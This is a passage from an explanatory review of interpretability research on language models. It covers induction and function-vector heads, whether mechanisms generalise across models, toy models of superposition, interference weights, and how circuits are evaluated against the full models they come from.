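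The results were quite different when they used a measure they call token-loss difference, which is similar to the one Olsson and colleagues used. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no noticeably greater effect than removing random heads.

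Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons for the conflict with earlier research. The most important is the metric, since token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy depend on different heads. The second is confounding, because earlier ablations of induction heads included heads that also behaved like function-vector heads. The third is scale. Earlier researchers often used small models to analyse the mechanism in detail, but in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds of head have similar effects on few-shot accuracy. A result from that model would have been misleading about their relative importance in the larger ones.

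Because of these exclusions, neither experiment ablates heads near the top of both rankings, so their contribution isn't counted for either kind of head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier researchers credited induction with effects that came from function-vector behaviour in such heads. But Yin and Steinhardt's own ablations remove whole heads, so they can't show which of a head's two behaviours was helping.

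### Heads that change during training

The two kinds of head also develop at different times. Yin and Steinhardt looked at eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

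One possible explanation is that induction helps these heads learn a more effective mechanism, which then replaces it. Another is that the heads still perform induction but also do other things, so less of their attention follows the induction pattern. Yin and Steinhardt find the second explanation hard to reconcile with their ablations, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously harms performance. But the first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

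Few-shot accuracy starts to improve around when induction heads appear, well before function-vector heads do. Induction could therefore matter more early in training than it does in the finished model, where Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Evidence that induction heads do matter

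Crosbie and Shutova had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) by studying larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured accuracy directly instead of token loss, so the choice of metric can't explain the disagreement.

In one of their tasks, the model sees four-letter sequences labelled "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, it sees pairs of words labelled "Foo" for a fruit and an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt after the researchers either altered the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores or removed a random 3% from the same layers.

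| Model and task | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

The effects on ordinary language tasks were in the same direction but less uniform. In Llama, removing 1% of heads cut the benefit of having examples by 63.8% on a task of judging whether sentences are subjective when those heads were induction heads, compared with 11.8% when they were random. On a hate-speech dataset, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

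Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, which are therefore open to the objection about confounding. Their blocking experiment is open to it too, even though it leaves the heads in place and prevents them only from attending to tokens that followed similar tokens earlier. A label follows every colon in these prompts, so the block also stops a head at the final colon from attending to any of the earlier labels. That would disable any head that uses the labels, including one that extracts the task from them.

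Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the right answer is always one of a few labels that already appear in the prompt, so a head can succeed by finding a similar example and copying its label. Copying helps little in a task such as antonyms. Both results could be correct if large models rely on induction for the first kind of task and on function vectors for the second. Crosbie and Shutova say that their ablations can't rule out other mechanisms alongside induction.

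### Follow-ups from 2026

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations with exclusions on three models they had trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. Another began with four layers and grew to 36 as the researchers duplicated blocks of layers during training. The third ran one block of eight layers twice. In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance, while induction heads mattered more for the improvement from early to late tokens.

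Their measurements also help explain why the two metrics disagree. When they removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing through the text. Token-loss difference doesn't capture damage that is the same at every token. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.2 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference between the two losses doesn't change, even though the model is worse at predicting both tokens.

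The balance between the two kinds of head varied with the model's design. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads were copies or descendants of just two heads from its original four layers. So measuring how much one model relies on induction doesn't establish how much another does, even when the two have similar depth and identical training data.

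Removing only the obvious induction heads can leave part of the mechanism working, so ablations that seem to show little effect need careful interpretation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads by their weights and reports that removing the group containing most of the induction heads eliminated nearly all of the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens. The five heads identified as induction heads by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of that ability, although the other heads in the group did almost nothing when tested individually.

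The other problem is that heads can have opposite effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) looked in three Pythia models at heads that respond to the labels in a prompt's examples. Some of these heads, which Wang calls writers, support the right answer, and others, which Wang calls cancellers, suppress it. Wang measured this support as the log-probability of the right answer minus the log-probability of the wrong one. In one test on Pythia-410M, setting eight writers to zero lowered this measure by 0.25, and setting six cancellers to zero raised it by 0.29. Removing all 14 together left it almost exactly the same, so a researcher who ran only that test could easily have concluded that none of them mattered.

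Wang's heads may not be function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's sense, because Wang selected them by a different procedure. The models were also poor at the tasks, getting only 55% to 61% of two-choice questions right. Some of the effects on accuracy depend on the type of ablation. On one of the two tasks, replacing the writers' outputs with averages instead of zeros made all three models more accurate. Still, Yin and Steinhardt also measured the total effect of removing a group of induction heads. That effect was small, but individual heads in the group could still affect the model's behaviour.

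### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

This variation in the importance of induction heads raises the question of what a researcher can reasonably infer about one model from another. Trott separates five ways two models might share a mechanism. Their components might perform the same function, form at similar points in training, occupy similar depths in the network, interact with other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions in the space of possible weights. A mechanism might therefore generalise in one of these ways but not another.

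Trott considers induction heads a promising case because they appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times, tend to be at similar relative depths and, by definition, work with a previous-token head. His own experiment on Pythia models covered only the simplest part of this mechanism, attention to the previous token. That attention emerged at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and the number of training steps alone predicted 95% of the variance in its strength across all the models. He notes that an attention pattern does not establish what a head does with the information.

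None of the five comparisons measures how much a behaviour depends on the mechanism. Induction heads can have the same function, timing, depth and partners in a 70-million-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one, yet matter for few-shot accuracy in the smaller model and hardly at all in the larger one. Yin and Steinhardt therefore treat their results as evidence against strong versions of universality, even though both kinds of head appear in models of many sizes.

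The training data may partly explain why both kinds are so widespread. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* that language has hidden structure at several levels, such as a topic that affects a whole text and a local context that affects one passage. A model can predict the next token better by combining clues from separate passages, and they argue that this favours both induction and function vectors. They trained transformers on artificial data with and without such levels, and the phenomena emerged only when the data had them. The same phenomena emerge in OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural language. This gives some reason to expect both mechanisms in a new language model, but not any particular division of work between them.

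### The same steps with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, give more encouraging evidence about learning from small models. They studied four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training on 300 billion tokens. For each task and checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

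Their most detailed results are for prompts like the earlier one about John and Mary at the store, which the model has to complete with "Mary". Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has already appeared. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the end. So induction heads also have a role in larger models outside few-shot learning.

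Individual heads changed roles during training, but the steps stayed the same. In Pythia-160M, for example, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. To check that the steps hadn't changed, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of ablating the heads for each step by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced that step. The heads that directly determine the answer scored above 70%, and those for the earlier steps generally scored above 50%. These scores remained stable through training and were also high in the larger models.

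The circuits differed in detail. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size, depending on the task. Pythia-160M's circuit also lacked a type of duplicate-detecting head that the larger models used. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied methods. All their models also came from one family with the same training data. Few-shot learning covers a much wider range of tasks, so their stable circuit does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's shifting balance of heads.

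### Comparing models without explaining them

Researchers had to know which mechanism they were looking for before making these comparisons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require a description of the mechanism. The idea is that if two models use the same mechanism, altering parts that are irrelevant to it should produce variants that are no closer to one model than to the other.

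They make the variants by changing components outside each model's circuit. Then they compare internal values, treating two models as similar if a linear transformation can turn one's values into the other's. In each of n rounds, they make two comparisons, one starting from each model, and add a point whenever a model is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model. If s is the total number of points, the score is

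congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models are indistinguishable, about half of the comparisons add a point, so s is about n and congruity is about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose methods they had written by hand. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list, two counted its entries, and each had 100 variants. Models that used the same method had high congruity. Different sorting methods averaged a congruity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting methods, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

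Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentences about John and Mary, where earlier research had found a different circuit in each family. Average congruity was 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. They conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to interpret Pythia-2.8B.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The only difference in method in this test was between models from different families. Models in the same family share training data and design, which could make their internal values similar even if their methods differed. Two of the smaller Pythia models also showed unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain. Calling the two Pythia models equivalent also means ignoring the duplicate-detecting heads that only the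 larger one uses.

The test also requires researchers to find the circuit in both models, so that they know which components they can safely alter. The small model can therefore save them only the work of interpreting the large model's circuit.

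## Testing toy models of how networks pack many features into few dimensions

Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, is a more general idea than modular addition or induction heads because it concerns how a network stores the information that all its mechanisms use. Researchers could at first demonstrate it, too, only in toy networks. If it also occurs in large models, the features in a layer overlap, and so do the weights that connect them to features in other layers. A researcher who had found every feature in a model might then still be unable to tell from its weights how the model works.

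### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values and then recover it. The input x has n values, one per feature. Each value is usually 0, meaning that the feature is absent, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes x into a vector Wx with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. The same matrix, transposed, then reads the features back out:

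x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. If all the directions were at right angles to each other, no feature would interfere with reading another, but m dimensions allow only m such directions.

Going beyond that limit is worthwhile when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A network could store the first feature and drop the second, for an average squared error of p. Or it could store the first as +1 and the second as −1, and use ReLU to read positive numbers as the first and negative numbers as the second. This works unless both features are present, when they cancel and the network outputs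 0 for both. The average squared error of this method is 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is below a half. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the error is 0.05 when the network drops one feature and 0.005 when it overlaps them.

With five equally important features in two dimensions, the trained network arranges the directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, about 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144°, about −0.81. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the five readouts before ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative readouts to 0. A negative b can remove the two 0.31s, but it also distorts the correct readout. For example, making every direction 20% longer and setting b to −0.45 gives almost exactly 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, but a feature with value 0.5 then comes out as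 0.27. Trained networks balance these two errors with a slightly negative b and slightly longer directions.

The pentagon fails on some combinations of features. If the first and third features are present with value 1, and b is zero, the network outputs only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for the second feature, which is absent. When each feature is present 5% of the time, two or more coincide on only about 2% of inputs, so these errors add little to the average loss. When each is present half the time, two or more coincide on 81% of inputs.

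Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained networks on five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and when they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five.

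### Do language models have overlapping features?

Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably carry over to real models. They were much less sure about the pentagons and other neat shapes, which they suspected were partly specific to the toy model.

Their main evidence about real models was that the toy model matched earlier observations. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, later layers contain more polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A possible reason is that later layers detect rarer features, such as a dog's floppy ear rather than an edge, and rarer features overlap more in the toy model. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if a network stores two features at right angles, one per neuron, and then rotates both directions by 45°, each neuron responds to both features even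 though the features still don't overlap.

A better test is to look for the features. If a layer stores many rare features as directions, each of its activations should be close to a sum of a few directions from a long list, and people should be able to interpret those directions. Researchers usually test this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to produce such sums. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied one to a one-layer language model and found features for Hebrew text and for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites similar results for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

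This is the best supported of the toy model's predictions, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A feature that people can easily describe may also play no part in the model's calculation.

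Failing to find a feature doesn't prove that it's absent. When two features share one dimension, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as the features get rarer. A researcher who tried only linear readouts could wrongly conclude that the network had lost the information.

### Loss and width

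The toy model also makes a numerical prediction about how a model's loss falls as its width m, the number of dimensions in its residual stream, increases. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this prediction on large models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*.

In their toy networks, some features were more common than others. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition by adding a training term that shortened or lengthened the features' directions. With little superposition, a network stored the most common features and dropped the rest. Its loss came from the dropped features, so the effect of extra width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, a network stored every feature, and its loss came from overlaps between their directions. When far more than m directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about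 1/√m, and the common features came close to this limit. Since the loss depends on the square of the overlaps, it should be proportional to 1/m, and it was for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature, and its row in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width should halve this part of the loss according to the toy model, but leaves 53% of it according to the fitted law.

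This is a close match for such a simple model, but superposition may not be the only cause. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps alone don't show that training arranged them efficiently. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and the toy model has no counterpart to the transformer's layers. Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to those layers shrinks at a similar rate, and they expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters. They also use tokens as features, and the more abstract features inside a model may not follow the same law.

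*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that, even in the toy model, loss falls inversely with width only above a critical width, where every feature has a direction. Below that width, some features have no direction, and loss depends only weakly on width.

### Features that aren't single directions

In the toy model, every feature is a single direction, and its strength is a distance along that direction. Elhage and colleagues also treated this as a hypothesis about real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which analyses regions of activation space instead of single directions, describes this assumption as perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two approaches.

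The circles in language models are counterexamples. Llama represents the months as points on a circle, which needs two dimensions, and GPT-J represents numbers as a helix that combines a line with several circles. Even if the two coordinates of a circle are counted as two features, they don't vary independently, whereas features in the basic toy model do. When one coordinate is near zero, the other is near its largest magnitude, and neither identifies a month by itself.

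*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* acknowledges that some readable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, but says sparse methods can still find local structure in them or treat a whole shape as one feature with several dimensions. The single-direction hypothesis therefore doesn't hold for every feature, but layers can still store more features than they have dimensions. Features also take up different numbers of dimensions, since a circle needs more than a single direction does.

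### Computing with overlapping features

Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks can also calculate with overlapping features. A network would then behave like a noisy copy of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. To test this, they trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were very rare, every neuron in the trained network helped compute several absolute values.

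They worked out how one such pair of features shared neurons. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then sends half of the result to the first output and twice the result to the second. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the neuron's value is 2. The first output correctly gets 1, but the second gets 4 instead of 0. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, the neuron's value is ½. The second output correctly gets 1, and the first gets ¼ instead of 0. Nearly all the interference is therefore from the first feature to the second. Another neuron pushes the second output below zero when x₁ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative number into 0.

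A later toy model, called compressed computation, seemed to demonstrate this more clearly. Its 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. A network that used each neuron for one input would compute 50 of the functions correctly and leave out the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than such a network would, apparently because it had spread all 100 functions across its neurons.

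Critics later traced the advantage to the task's setup. A fixed random matrix carried the inputs into the network and back out, and because its directions overlapped slightly, a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. The neurons lowered the loss by correcting this leakage. Without the leakage, the network did no better than one that ignored half the functions. Shi and colleagues describe the matter as disputed. At the least, the case shows that a network's beating an obvious baseline is not enough to identify its mechanism, even in a toy network.

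Mathematical constructions provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose a network of width D has to contain many small circuits of width d, only a few of which are active on any input. If each circuit has its own neurons, the network can fit D/d of them. But a layer of the large network has about D² weights, and a layer of a small circuit has about d², so the network has enough weights for up to D²/d² circuits. With D = 1,000 and d = 10, that's 10,000 circuits instead of 100.

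To fit in more than 100 small circuits, a designer can replace each neuron of a circuit with a group of neurons in the large network. The groups overlap, but any two share only a few neurons. Averaging over a group reduces the interference from other circuits, and a nonlinear step can remove small errors before they reach the next layer. As with the pentagon, this works only while few circuits are active at once. Correcting errors also uses some of the network's capacity, so the number of weights is an upper limit on how much can fit.

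A network needs more dimensions to compute features than to store them. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that, for certain families of true-or-false tasks, a network of fixed depth and width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. The number of dimensions needed to store those outputs grows only with the logarithm of how many there are. So a layer that stores a huge number of features may not be able to compute that many. The constructions show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

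### When the weights overlap too

If two layers each store features in superposition, the connections between those features must share weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this with the same toy network. They treated WᵀW as the virtual weights, the direct linear effects of each input feature on each output feature. Since the network's task is to copy its input, each feature should ideally have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature. In the pentagon, the weights between different features are instead 0.31 and −0.81. These are interference weights, which exist only because the features share two dimensions.

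Olah and colleagues consider several definitions of interference that might work in other networks. One is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones, but nobody knows the ideal weights for a language model. Under another, a virtual weight is useful if removing it on its own raises the loss, and interference otherwise. This definition doesn't require the ideal weights, but the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so testing all of them in a large model is impractical.

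In a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, useful weights were easy to distinguish from interference weights. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They then trained networks on a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. In these networks, useful weights and interference weights had much the same range of sizes, so discarding the small weights could not separate them. The base64 feature in the one-layer language model had shown a similar overlap.

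Olah and colleagues call these results very preliminary. They suspect interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a model from its weights. They also aren't sure safety researchers can ignore these weights, even after identifying them. Interference weights are part of the model and can affect its output. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs slightly altered to cause errors) more than tripled as superposition formed.

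### From "IN" to "utions"

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained language model they had built small enough to examine in full. It has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons, and tracked the transcoder's errors separately. They computed all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and the scores for the next token.

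On the direct path from the current token to the next one, one matrix maps the current token into the residual stream and another maps the residual stream to scores for the next token. Together they have about 2.1 million entries. Their product has a virtual weight for every pairing of 4,096 current tokens with 4,096 possible next tokens, or nearly 17 million. Training can't set 17 million weights independently by adjusting 2.1 million numbers, so changing one virtual weight also changes others.

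Turner and colleagues gave virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the scores of all possible next tokens, and Var_p(a) is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. E is the average over a large body of text. The result estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight that affects only the score of token j, it becomes

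effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the strength of the token or feature that the weight comes from. Suppose s and w are both 1. If the model gives token j a probability of 50%, the effectiveness is 0.125. If the probability is 0.01%, it is only 0.00005. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model make its target very unlikely whenever its source is active.

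A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it. A negative value means that the weight makes predictions worse.

Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model has to complete with "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the next-token scores is the one for "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight changes the prediction, it raises the probability of a wrong answer. The most effective weights from "IN" are about a thousand times as effective. When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". The other top tokens were also upper-case and plausible.

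The model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths gives "E" the highest score. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". "E" scores fairly well on all three, which gives it the highest total. Anyone who explained the paths separately would find three wrong predictions and would have to add up the scores to see why the model is right.

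A weight's size can be a useful guide to whether it helps. A feature for Chinese text, for example, has large, helpful weights to the tokens that begin Chinese characters. Size is a worse guide for a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, because its largest weights favour Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

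Even large weights that do affect a feature can suggest the wrong explanation of it. One feature is active at line breaks in computer code. It relies on attention to recognise code, while negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from responding to those tokens. Its largest positive weights on the direct path come from positions in the text, which could suggest that it detects position. However, the attention path also carries information about position, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The researchers found the negative weights by sorting for effectiveness, and these weights explain more about the feature than the large positive ones do.

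### Why the authors blame the choice of basis

If most virtual weights were interference, researchers could remove them and read the rest as an explanation of the model. Turner and colleagues removed weights starting with those that had the least effect. The loss began at 3.38 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Removing 70% of the weights raised it by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first worked much worse.

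But the remaining 30% of the virtual weights still number about 99 million, 34 times the original model's parameter count. When the researchers kept only 1%, which roughly matches that count, performance got much worse.

To find out whether a better way of choosing weights would help, they directly measured how helpful each weight was in a random sample of 7,765. Of these, 47.6% had a positive average effect over a billion tokens of text. Some of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the sample. If the sample is representative, a model that kept every helpful weight would still have tens of millions of weights.

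Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem is mostly the basis, the set of units they computed weights between. A model can need many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose that 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 others can begin one. With tokens as the units, the rule that a new word follows a finished one takes a million weights. With an extra unit for "a word has just ended", it takes 1,000 weights into the unit and 1,000 out. Removing harmful weights can't turn the first description into the second, because all million weights are helpful.

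This diagnosis is plausible, but the researchers haven't yet found a basis that confirms it. They acknowledge that several transcoder features are still polysemantic and that the attention heads probably are too. The percentage also depends on how much helpfulness a researcher is willing to give up. Most of the helpful weights help very little, and they estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample. That would still be about 8 million weights, and removing many at once could have effects that the individual measurements don't predict. The model's loss was also still falling when training stopped, so longer training might change its interference weights.

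The toy model correctly predicted that a trained language model would contain large weights that serve no purpose. Weights divide cleanly in the simplest toy model, but in the language model their effectiveness varies continuously, and helpful and harmful weights are mixed in the middle of the range. Nearly all of the most effective weights are helpful, so a researcher can use effectiveness to find important connections, but not to get a list of them that is both complete and short.

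A large virtual weight between two readable features is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the connection. Anyone trying to read a model from its weights also needs to know when the source feature is active, what the other paths contribute and whether the target is a plausible output at that point. Measuring all of this took a lot of computation even for one layer, and Turner and colleagues say that their scores don't scale well to the largest models. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs largely to avoid interference weights. These graphs trace the connections active on a single prompt, so they explain the model only on that prompt.

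## Testing a circuit against the model it was cut from

A model's weights are hard to read directly, so most researchers start from a single behaviour and look for the circuit behind it. They choose a task and a metric, search for a small set of components, ablate everything else, and compare what is left with the full model. If the two score about the same, the circuit seems to explain the behaviour. However, a circuit can score well without working the way the full model does, and the usual tests don't reliably detect this.

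### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one, in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues' metric is the right name's score minus the wrong name's, which averages 3.56.

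The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works in much the same steps as the Pythia circuits for this task. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name mostly pass on the position where that name first appeared, and to a lesser extent which name it was. Besides the usual name movers, the circuit has two negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer.

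To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with an average over a set of sentences. Every sentence in the task repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated. They instead used sentences with the same wording but three different names. They left all the MLP layers running, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The 26 heads therefore depend on a good deal of calculation that the circuit doesn't explain.

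Wang and colleagues then defined three criteria. Let F(C) be the average score difference when only the circuit C is working, and F(M) the same for the full model M. The first criterion is faithfulness, which they measured by

|F(M) − F(C)|

The circuit's score difference was 0.46 below the model's, or 87% of it. This comparison shows only how closely the scores agree, not whether the circuit and the model reach them in the same way.

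Faithfulness can miss a whole mechanism. Suppose that a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit containing one route is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of what the model does. The second criterion, completeness, catches this by removing the same components K from both the circuit and the model. The gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. If K is the route that the researcher found, the circuit has nothing left, but the model still gets the answer through the other route.

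The third criterion, minimality, requires every component v in the circuit to matter. Wang and colleagues asked whether there is some set K of other components such that removing v changes the score once K is gone. Requiring the score to drop when v alone is removed would be too strict, because in the example with two routes, removing part of one has no effect while the other works.

Every head passed the minimality test, though a few barely did. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets, or all the heads of one type, the gap between the circuit and the model stayed small. But when they built up the set to remove one component at a time, always choosing the component that widened the gap most, the gap reached as much as 3.09. That is nearly as large as the model's entire score difference, so the circuit is missing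 something important.

They also tested a simpler circuit, without the negative name movers or the backup heads that take over when the main name movers are removed. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but tests with random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete. Anyone who chose between the two by faithfulness alone would have picked the worse explanation.

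Still, the circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

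### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure depends partly on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that researchers have to make: how finely to divide the model, whether to remove components or single connections, what value to insert, at which token positions to insert it, whether to damage a working run or repair a broken one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

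What researchers remove from the model, and what they put in its place, changes what the circuit has to do. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between particular heads, but tested it by removing whole heads. The remaining heads could therefore still communicate through connections that weren't part of the circuit. Replacing the removed outputs with averages preserves whatever is the same in all the prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next. Using zeros removes that information as well, so the circuit has to supply it. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, and that the task the circuit has to perform depends on the ablation.

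The choice of ablation can greatly change the size of the circuit a search finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran one automatic search on the indirect-object task with two kinds of ablation and the same cut-off for keeping connections. The circuits averaged 353 connections when they replaced removed connections with values from altered prompts, and 2,195 when they used zeros, with slightly lower accuracy.

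### Training models to have small circuits

GPT-2's training did nothing to make its circuits easy to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build models whose circuits would be. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons, which should reduce superposition.

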